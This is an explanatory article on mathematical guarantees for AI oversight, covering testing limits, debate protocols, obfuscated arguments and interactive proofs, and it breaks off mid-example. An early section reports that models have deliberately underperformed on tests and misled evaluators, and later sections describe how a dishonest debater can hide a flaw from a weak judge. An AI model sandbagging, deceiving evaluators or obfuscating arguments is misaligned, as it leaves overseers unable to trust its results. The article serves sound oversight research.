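# What complexity theory and game theory can prove about the alignment, reliability and interpretability of machine learning systems

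## What does it mean to prove something about a learned system?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most such systems today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks. An engineer who reads a model's weights learns very little about what it will do next. Researchers in theoretical computer science and economics have therefore started trying to prove mathematically when people can check a system's answers, explain its behaviour, correct it or rely on it, and when no method would let them.

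A system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. It is reliable if its outputs are correct across the inputs it will meet, including unusual ones. It is interpretable to the degree that people can follow the computation that leads to an output. For example, a hospital program might read sixty yes-or-no facts about a patient and recommend a dose of a drug. If training rewarded it for patients' satisfaction scores, it may prescribe whatever pleases them, which would make it misaligned even if it does so skilfully. It is unreliable if it gets the dose wrong for patients with a rare combination of illnesses. It is interpretable if a pharmacist can trace which facts led to the dose, and through which steps.

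### Why testing runs out

Sixty yes-or-no facts make 2⁶⁰ possible patients, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, so testing the program on all of them would take more than 36,000 years at a million trials a second. (A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.) Engineers therefore test a sample. Suppose they try 10,000 patients at random and see no overdose. If the true overdose rate were 3 in 10,000, they would still see none about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result is decent evidence against any higher rate and weaker evidence against any lower one. A hospital chain that treats ten million patients could have 3,000 overdoses without contradicting the test.

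More samples shrink that figure but never bring it to zero, and it is valid only if future patients resemble the sample. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, says that testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. Capable systems are harder still to test, because models have deliberately underperformed on tests and misled their evaluators, according to a magazine story summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents in Check* (2026). If a system can tell a test from real use on the ward, the engineers are sampling the wrong behaviour.

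### The parts of a theorem

A proof can cover all 2⁶⁰ possible patients at once, just as a proof about even numbers covers every even number without listing them. How much it covers depends on the exact definitions and assumptions behind the claim being proved, such as "the program never recommends an overdose".

To prove something about a learned system, we first have to model it as a mathematical object, such as a function that takes sixty bits and returns a drug dose. A proof about that function covers only the weights the system had when it was modeled. It doesn't cover a nurse entering the wrong information or changes to the weights from later retraining. Including the nurse in the model makes the claim much more useful, but usually much harder to prove.

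The proof also uses assumptions that it does not establish, such as that the table of safe limits is correct. If that assumption is false, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the hospital. Guarantees about training depend especially heavily on assumptions. Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 to do this kind of research, describes an asymptotic guarantee as an assurance that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks. Resolution does not aim to supply them for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees from assumptions about the training process, then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible.

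A claim that a dosing program "never" gives an overdose is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input. An average-case guarantee holds only on average over a stated distribution of inputs. If we weaken "never" to "for 99.99% of possible patients", about 10¹⁴ of them may still get an overdose. A hospital might accept that if those patients hardly ever come in, but the weaker guarantee doesn't protect against someone who picks the input to do harm. A hardness result is a proof, given some standard assumption, that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem. A theorem that no efficient method can vet every conceivable dosing program therefore leaves open whether this hospital's program is easy to vet.

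Whether a guarantee holds can depend on who picks the input and how much they can compute. Suppose the overdose occurs for exactly one combination of the sixty facts, which a dishonest supplier chose at random. An outsider who can make a million guesses has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. An outsider with unlimited time will always find it, and the supplier already knows it. We can therefore prove that no outsider limited to a million guesses finds the overdose, except with negligible probability, but the claim is false without that limit. Cryptographers have worked for decades with guarantees that assume a limit on the attacker's computation.

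Some models include parties that make choices, such as a supplier, an attacker or a second AI system. Proving something about these models requires a solution concept, which is a rule for which combination of choices to expect. Suppose the hospital buys two dosing programs and trains them by rewarding each whenever the two agree. It is stable for both to recommend the correct dose, because neither gains by changing its recommendation alone. For the same reason, it is just as stable for both to recommend the maximum dose for every patient. It is therefore true that some stable outcome is free of overdoses, but this is nearly worthless as a guarantee because the programs could settle on a different stable outcome. A useful guarantee would be that every stable outcome is free of overdoses, which is false here. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists which solution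 concept suits AI systems as an open question, partly because programs that can show one another their code may be able to make commitments that people cannot.

### Measures of difficulty

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of that size. Checking whether the dosing program gives one particular patient a dose above the limit is in P, because the time needed to run the network grows in proportion to the network's size.

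NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that anyone can check quickly. One example is "Is there any patient for whom the program recommends an overdose?" The certificate is a description of such a patient, which can be checked by running the program once. Finding that patient may be infeasible, and if none exists, there is no known general way to prove it with a short certificate. Testing has the same limitation, since passing tests don't rule out an overdose for an untested patient.

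PSPACE allows any amount of time but limits memory to a fixed power of the input's size. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts sixty moves. A computer can check every line of play one after another, reusing the same memory, so it needs little memory even though the number of lines is astronomical. A forced win has no obvious short certificate, because the winner needs an answer to every possible reply. Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, and hardness results generally rely on an assumption of this kind.

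Proofs that involve a human usually model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, with each question counted as one step. If the person vetting the dosing program sometimes asks a pharmacist whether a side effect is acceptable, the theorist can treat the pharmacist as an oracle and doesn't need a theory of how pharmacists think. However, the pharmacist's habitual mistakes then carry over into the result.

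In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted judge (the verifier) by answering questions. In the textbook example, a colour-blind judge gets good reason to believe that two balls differ in colour. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours really differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. This illustrates completeness, which means that a truthful prover can get a true claim accepted. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. This illustrates soundness, which means that the judge rejects false claims with high probability.

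In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced a standard for learning called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires that a function learned from random examples have a small error with high probability. Suppose one of N candidate rules is the true one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that perfectly fits (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples has an error rate of at most ε. For a million candidates, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, about 1,700 examples are enough. The error rate is defined on the distribution that supplied the examples, so the learned rule may do far worse on inputs from a different distribution.

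### Games, and a theorem in full

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A defender divides guards between two targets, L and R, and an attacker with half the guards' total strength strikes one target. The stronger side at that target wins a point from the other. A coin toss decides a tie at L, and the defender wins a tie at R.

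Suppose the defender has guards of strength 1, 1 and 4, so the attacker has strength 3. The guards cannot be split evenly, the attacker's best plan is to choose a target by tossing a fair coin, and the players break even on average. If the guards instead have strengths 1, 2 and 3, the defender can put exactly 3 on each side. Her best plan is to do so with probability 2/3 and to overload L otherwise. The attacker's best plan is to strike L with probability 2/3, and the defender wins a third of a point on average. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

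In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader publicly commits first and a follower then responds. Cake-cutting has this structure: one person cuts, the other chooses first, and the cutter cuts evenly because they can foresee the choice. Newsroom America gives cake-cutting as the classic case of mechanism design, which means writing rules that lead people to behave as one wants. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other players do, so the theorist need not guess what they will do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the lot is worth £100 to a bidder, bidding £100 is dominant. Bidding less changes the bidder's result only when it loses them a lot that would have cost less than £100, and bidding more changes it only when it wins them a lot that costs more than £100.

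Mattsson and colleagues built the guard game to study a familiar trick, in which a chatbot refuses to help a user upset a coworker but lists the tactics for a user who claims to be the intended victim. They wanted to know whether a clever enough adviser could help the defender and not the attacker without knowing which of them is asking. In the guard game, the attacker needs to know whether the guards split evenly. This is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. With several hundred guards, whose strengths are irregular numbers hundreds of digits long, an attacker may have no practical way to find out. But if the adviser publishes the defender's best plan, the attacker can tell from it whether the guards split evenly. So if an adviser who speaks to both sides at once gives the defender her best plan in every game,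 the attacker can work out his own in every game too. The paper proves the same for almost all zero-sum games described by a table of payoffs. Once the attacker has the defender's best strategy, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations.

The result depends on its assumptions. If the adviser can speak privately to the defender, the conflict disappears. If the attacker has enough computing power to solve the game unaided, he plays at full strength whatever the adviser does. If the players lack information instead of computing time, the answer varies from game to game. In one of the paper's examples, two players each search one of two places for a treasure and share it if they both find it. A private tip raises the defender's average share from 1/2 to 3/4, but a public tip leaves it at 1/2. In another example, the adviser can publish part of what it knows and help the defender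 as much as possible without helping the attacker. The result also depends on the game being zero-sum. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because help and harm have exact definitions in them, but they do not think most real-world interactions are zero-sum.

### Where the agenda came from

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, as did László Babai independently. By 1990 theorists had shown that a judge limited to polynomial time can use them to check any claim in PSPACE. The prover in these proofs was a mathematical convenience with unlimited computing power. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using AI systems as provers, with two of them debating before a human judge. Debate became a leading candidate for scalable oversight, in which a weaker judge supervises a system whose work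 it could not check unaided.

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 30 July 2025, the institute opened the Alignment Project, an international fund. Its research agenda includes a complexity strand and a game theory strand, the latter on incentives that steer strategic AI systems towards good equilibria. The institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* raises the questions of when each oversight method has desirable equilibria, when it is provably impossible, and how large its errors can get.

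The fund began with over £15 million. By February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Morris and colleagues have since suggested a way to discourage models from underperforming on tests, in which a model earns a higher reward the better its answers forecast those of another model. The Institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the Institute expects to run other academic grants.

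Irving and others from the Institute's alignment team have founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that works on the mathematics of learning. In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Goldwasser co-founded RESI with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They take cryptography as their model, where researchers stopped patching broken ciphers once they had exact definitions of security and schemes that met them under explicit assumptions. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute two months later; its first full research semester begins in January 2027,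 as Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported.

Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which began in August 2026, covers voting paradoxes, calibration, debate and the question of when a machine should let people switch it off. Some of these topics have much more developed theory than others. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of work on language models, found stronger formal guarantees in research on learning from people's preferences than in many studies of social interaction, simulation and long-term change.

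## Can a weak judge check a stronger system by having two systems argue?

A beginner at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions play on from that position and count the score at the end, which is decent evidence of who was ahead. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems similarly. Two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, people can use the opening answer without running the debate.

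In one example, two players, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of relevant factors, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. Unlike lawyers, the players have no assigned sides, and both may open with the same answer.

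The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree if both players pick their strongest reply at every turn and "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat the second condition as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and fail for others.

### Moves and replies

To prove a theorem about debate, we can replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and give the two players, Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power. If H has to answer a question q by itself, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice can first make a statement x, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is". These are the problems in NP, with x as the certificate. If Bob can then reply with a statement y, Alice wins when she has an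 x that makes H accept whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for every".

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question. Alice chooses the statements that follow a "there is", and Bob chooses the ones that follow a "for every". If the answer is "yes", Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is "no", Bob can win whatever Alice does. So if both play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by checking who wins.

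Counting primes is an example of how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The true counts are 4 and 2, so she must misstate at least one to reach 7, and she says 4 and 3. Bob challenges the upper range. Alice splits it into 8–11 with one prime and 12–15 with two, and Bob picks 12–15, where the only prime is 13. Alice then says that there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks 14–15, and Alice has to name the prime, so she names 15. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up in each round and that 15 is 3 × 5. The debate takes four rounds for 16 numbers and would take sixty for 2⁶⁰. The same halving works for a deterministic simulation with exponentially many steps, because the players can narrow their disagreement down to one step.

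Bob's job is far harder than the judge's. To pick the correct half every time, he has to know how many primes it contains. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10³⁰ steps when n is 200. They call the theorem an analogy for this reason, and don't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### How much the judge has to read

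Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to decide correctly. Its main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes down the value at every gate of a circuit that computes the answer, where a gate is one logical step with two inputs. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the values of that gate's output and two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates.

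The judge's own work is also a computation, so the trick applies to it too. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty one. A polynomial-time judge takes polynomially many steps, so Bob can identify one with on the order of log n bits. Every problem in PSPACE therefore needs only on the order of log n bits of reading. Conversely, any problem that can be judged with this little reading is in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE that allows a crib sheet of polynomial length for each input size. This is because a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, and the players can leave out the rest.

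The judge can't manage with much less. If the answer depends on every one of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach any of them, and ℓ yes-or-no readings can lead it to at most about 2^ℓ different bits. For a million-bit input, ℓ must therefore be at least about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 readings for an input of that size, however hard the problem is, but strictly this is only the minimum. Their formula gives 33 bits if the judge's circuit has a billion gates and 63 if it has 10¹⁸, which is still very little next to a million. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong a third of the time lowers the minimum by three bits at most.

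Bob can find the faulty gate because the theorem assumes the players have unlimited computing power. Alice can write out the judge's steps because everyone knows the judge's circuit, but nobody has such a circuit for a human rater.

### Judgement as a black box

Theorists get around this by modelling human judgement as an oracle, O, which both the players and the judge can call. In the training setup of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a player's call stands for the model's prediction of what a person would say, while a judge's call stands for a question to an actual person. Human labour is therefore measured by the number of calls the judge makes, however many the players make.

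A theorem relativizes if it stays true whatever function the oracle O computes, provided all parties can call O. Its proof may use O's answers but can't depend on how O produces them. The theorem that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE does not relativize, because its proof rewrites the whole computation as a polynomial and evaluates it at points that correspond to no real input. There is no obvious way to do that when O is a human judgment, such as a pharmacist's opinion about a side effect. The theorem is false for some oracles, and so is the PCP theorem, by which a judge can test a suitably encoded proof by reading three bits of it at random.

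Debate does relativize. Once halving has narrowed a dispute to the single step "the pharmacist would accept this side effect", the judge asks the pharmacist. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) says the need for proofs that relativize led researchers to debate, and quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues look for single-prover proofs that work when the oracle or the computation has some extra structure.

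### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word early on and later pick whichever meaning helped. They countered this by questioning a copy of the debater that had not seen the later rounds. (In the human trials, teammates stood in for the copy.) But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate.

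Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can run a fast test which proves that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this with two sub-claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which, because knowing would help to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on factoring being infeasible. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater faces the same problem.

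This example looks suspicious because searching for factors is obviously an odd way to settle the matter. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably learn to reject it. Other cases are harder to spot. Their general recipe is to support a false conclusion with a sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, and then to argue both that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the conclusion. This works perfectly in pure logic. Let F be false and let A be any statement whose truth nobody in the debate can determine. Then exactly one of "A" and "A implies F" is false, because "A implies F" is true exactly when A is false. The debater can defend each of the two the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 sub-claims, and exactly one of them is false. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had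 been studying.

A judge can't just distrust all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. A partial tree of one honest argument already had around 30 nodes, with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at any end point was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater does about RSA-2048. A judge who checks one step at random will nearly always find it correct, whichever debater is lying.

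Experts are particularly vulnerable to this problem. A physicist may know an answer from having seen a hundred similar problems, but the step-by-step argument that a layperson can follow may be structured so differently that the physicist's experience doesn't help find an error in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic. They argued that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions that come with a written argument of polynomial length. Theorists call this class MA, and it is much smaller than PSPACE.

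### Write out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works within this limit. It requires that the honest player win using only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, while the judge does far less work than either. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob reads all of it and points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. If the argument has T steps, the players need time on the order of T log T, which is about 20 million for a million-step argument. The judge makes a constant number of calls to the oracle however long the argument is. Alice can't hide a flaw by obfuscating, because Bob can go through every step and predict what a person would say about it.

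This kind of debate is intended for tasks like drafting a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A rater would read only a few sentences of the contract.

People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also considers an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan says to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and states that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. When the procedure calls for a random choice, each player supplies a random number and they add the two, so neither can steer the result.

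Small errors can add up. If Alice misstates each of a million probabilities by a millionth, no sample of raters will notice, but the final answer could change completely. The theorem therefore assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz, which means that if every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than K points. The number of calls to the judge grows in proportion to K². For the most sensitive procedures, K is about as large as T, and debate then saves the judge no work. Even for K = 1, the published constants require the judge to sample a disputed judgement about 20 million times, so the theorem shows how the number of calls grows but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many raters to hire. A version whose proof Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

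The more serious restriction is that Alice has to write out her full justification. If she is a programming system submitting a large code change, she must document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The original proposal let the players examine one disputed function and ignore the rest.

### Put a probability on every sub-claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the zooming by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true, and doesn't need to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she says Bob's probability is wrong, and must say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this for d rounds, until they reach a question the human can answer directly.

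Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the candidate factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range does, but neither he nor Alice knows which, so he gives each of her 100 sub-claims a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one she picks is almost certainly true, and Bob's estimate is then off by one percentage point. If she splits that range into 100 smaller ones, his estimate for the next sub-claim she picks will be off by about a hundredth of a point. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so it is close to zero.

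The stability condition is meant to stop Bob from defeating honest arguments in the same way, by expressing a little doubt about everything. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If the conclusion depends on all 100 sub-claims being true, ρ is 100, since a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one of them is false. If it depends only on a majority being true, and well over half are, ρ can be as low as 3 or 4.

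If the argument is stable, Bob loses more than he gains by being evasive. Part of Alice's reward in each round depends on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his previous ones, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round. Suppose Bob misstates the probability of the main claim by ε, which gains him ε/ρ^(d+1) at the start. To stay consistent, he needs an error of at least ε/ρ in some sub-claim, then ε/ρ² in the next round, and so on. His error can shrink by a factor of ρ each round, but the stakes grow just as fast. By the time his probability is checked against the human's answer, he has lost at least ε/ρ^d, which is ρ times what he gained. So if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

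The other half of the theorem covers a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If some simple test that uses Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof nudges them in the direction the test indicates, and after a limited number of nudges no such test is left. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every nudge requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find one.

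That Bob can also be very large, because his size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for 5 sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q is a small constant.

Because the construction begins with a fixed Alice, the guarantee applies to Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice leads and Bob follows. In every approximate equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. This probability is averaged over a distribution of questions, so it does not bound the chance of error on any particular one. The guarantee also requires stable, answerable arguments for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 rounds and ε = 1%, at most about one question in 25,600 may lack a stable argument, and at most the same fraction may lack an answerable one. I would be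 surprised if any natural collection of hard questions met these conditions.

An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it with the definition above, and they are listed as co-authors on the July 2026 revision. In the corrected version, Alice still loses if she is right but has only unstable arguments, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones and rejects both.

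### Check where a mistake would matter

The three of them then found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but now she states which are true and which are false. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. At the end, the human answers a single question, and Alice loses if she gave a different answer.

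Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published studies of a drug show that it works, and she counts 66 of them, or two thirds, as sound studies in its favour. If her main claim is false, at most 49 studies support the drug, so she has miscounted at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the probability that she miscounted it is therefore at least 17/66, slightly over 1/4. As the number of studies grows, this bound approaches (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and ρ is the inverse of that limit, 4.

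Suppose each study rests on 99 further sub-claims of the same kind, and each of those rests on 99 more. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints. Bob follows one random path down it, and if Alice's main claim is false, he ends at a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³ = 1/64. He has a 63% chance of exposing her in about 64 runs, and a 99% chance in 293. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so repetition only takes her more time.

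If Alice counts only 50 of the 99 studies as favourable, a single false one overturns her majority. Bob's chance of picking it is 1/50, and over three levels his chance falls to 1 in 125,000. The number of runs depends heavily on her margin:

| Studies Alice counts in favour, out of 99 | False ones needed to overturn the majority | ρ | Runs over three levels, about ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
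| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Bob points out that 50 of 99 is too fragile, and Alice loses even if exactly 50 studies support the drug. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable where people have to judge each study, since we should be suspicious of a conclusion that a single doubtful judgement could reverse.

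In general, ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a nonnegative weight, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ, and Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to the weights that give this total. In the example, any 17 of the 66 favourable studies form a sensitive block, so each favourable study gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17. If the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims, each one is a sensitive block by itself, and ρ is 99. The constant in the stability condition of prover-estimator debate is also ρ, so both protocols handle the same arguments.

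The proof starts by supposing that Alice's conclusion is wrong. The sub-claims she answered wrongly must then form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would correct the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim in the block with a probability of at least 1/ρ. That sub-claim is itself a wrong conclusion one level down, so the same reasoning applies. After d levels, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ^d of reaching a question on which the human contradicts Alice.

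The proof requires Bob to understand only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't need to know or suspect which ones are false, so an obfuscated argument doesn't work against him. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both players because it wins whatever the opponent does (for Bob, with high probability after enough runs). Training therefore no longer has to find a Bob suited to one particular Alice.

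A long chain of reasoning still takes many runs to check. Before this protocol existed, the UK AI Security Institute noted in a list of open problems about debate that most real computations contain at least one unstable step. For example, a system might restate a question before collecting evidence, and a bad restatement would ruin everything after it. The new protocol can handle one such step if Bob's limit allows it. The step has two sub-claims that must both hold ("the restatement is right" and "the evidence supports the restated claim"), so ρ = 2 and the number of runs doubles. But a mathematical proof consists entirely of such steps. Splitting a million-step proof in half 20 times gives 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, which is no better than reading the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that debaters write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language that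 lets a computer check every step, and keep debate for the parts that depend on fuzzier evidence.

### The cost of not looking inside

No protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues proved that if every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, then a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must make at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d calls to the oracle. For the 66-of-99 argument with three levels and a 10% error rate, that means at least 47 calls. The bound holds for each such argument individually, not just for a few contrived cases. It holds even if the checker sees the entire tree, has unlimited computing power and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. It assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different.

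To see why, suppose Alice's claim is true and the checker makes m calls to the oracle. Because the argument is sensitive, there is always a set of end points of the tree whose reversal would make the claim false, and the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If the oracle's answers on that set are reversed and the checker asks about none of them, it gets the same answers as before and gives the same verdict, which is now wrong.

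The bound counts Bob's calls together with the judge's, so it doesn't conflict with the judge reading only 20 bits of a million-bit input. In that case Bob has unlimited power, and his work to find the error isn't counted. The bound also allows debate to save human time. If Bob can predict people's answers accurately, he could search the whole tree himself and bring the judge a single question, as in doubly-efficient debate, but in the example this would take him up to 99³ units of work.

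Every theoretical result on debate so far has used the black-box model, and Li and colleagues take their bound as a reason to relax it. The single-prover theorem for PSPACE shows how much a judge can gain without the black-box restriction. They consider this implausible for human judgement, though, because it would mean something like reading the code that produces a person's opinions. Some weaker assumption about how people judge might be enough. Another possibility is to make better use of Bob, who in practice will be about as capable as Alice. Under the new protocol he only samples, and he might do better if he could exploit the limits on what Alice can compute.

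## Can a single untrusted system prove that its answers are right?

Debate protects people only if one of the two systems argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the systems deserves trust. Interactive proofs need only one system, the prover. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time judge can check a prover's answers through such a proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE, which means that the two classes contain exactly the same problems.

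### Checking a count with three random numbers

The proof turns a claim about a computation into a claim about a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, just as two different straight lines meet in at most one. So if a prover replaces the true polynomial with a false one, the false one will nearly always have the wrong value at a random point.

Suppose a dosing program flags any patient who has both condition x and condition y, or who has condition z. It flags five of the eight possible patients. We can write the rule as g(x, y, z) = xy + z − xyz, which equals 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for any other. A dishonest prover claims that the sum of g over all eight patients is 6. The judge and the prover do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

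The judge asks for the total as a function of x, summed over y and z. The true function is x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The prover needs them to add up to 6, so it sends the false function 2x + 2. The judge then picks x = 10 at random, and the prover has to defend the value 22, although the true function gives 12.

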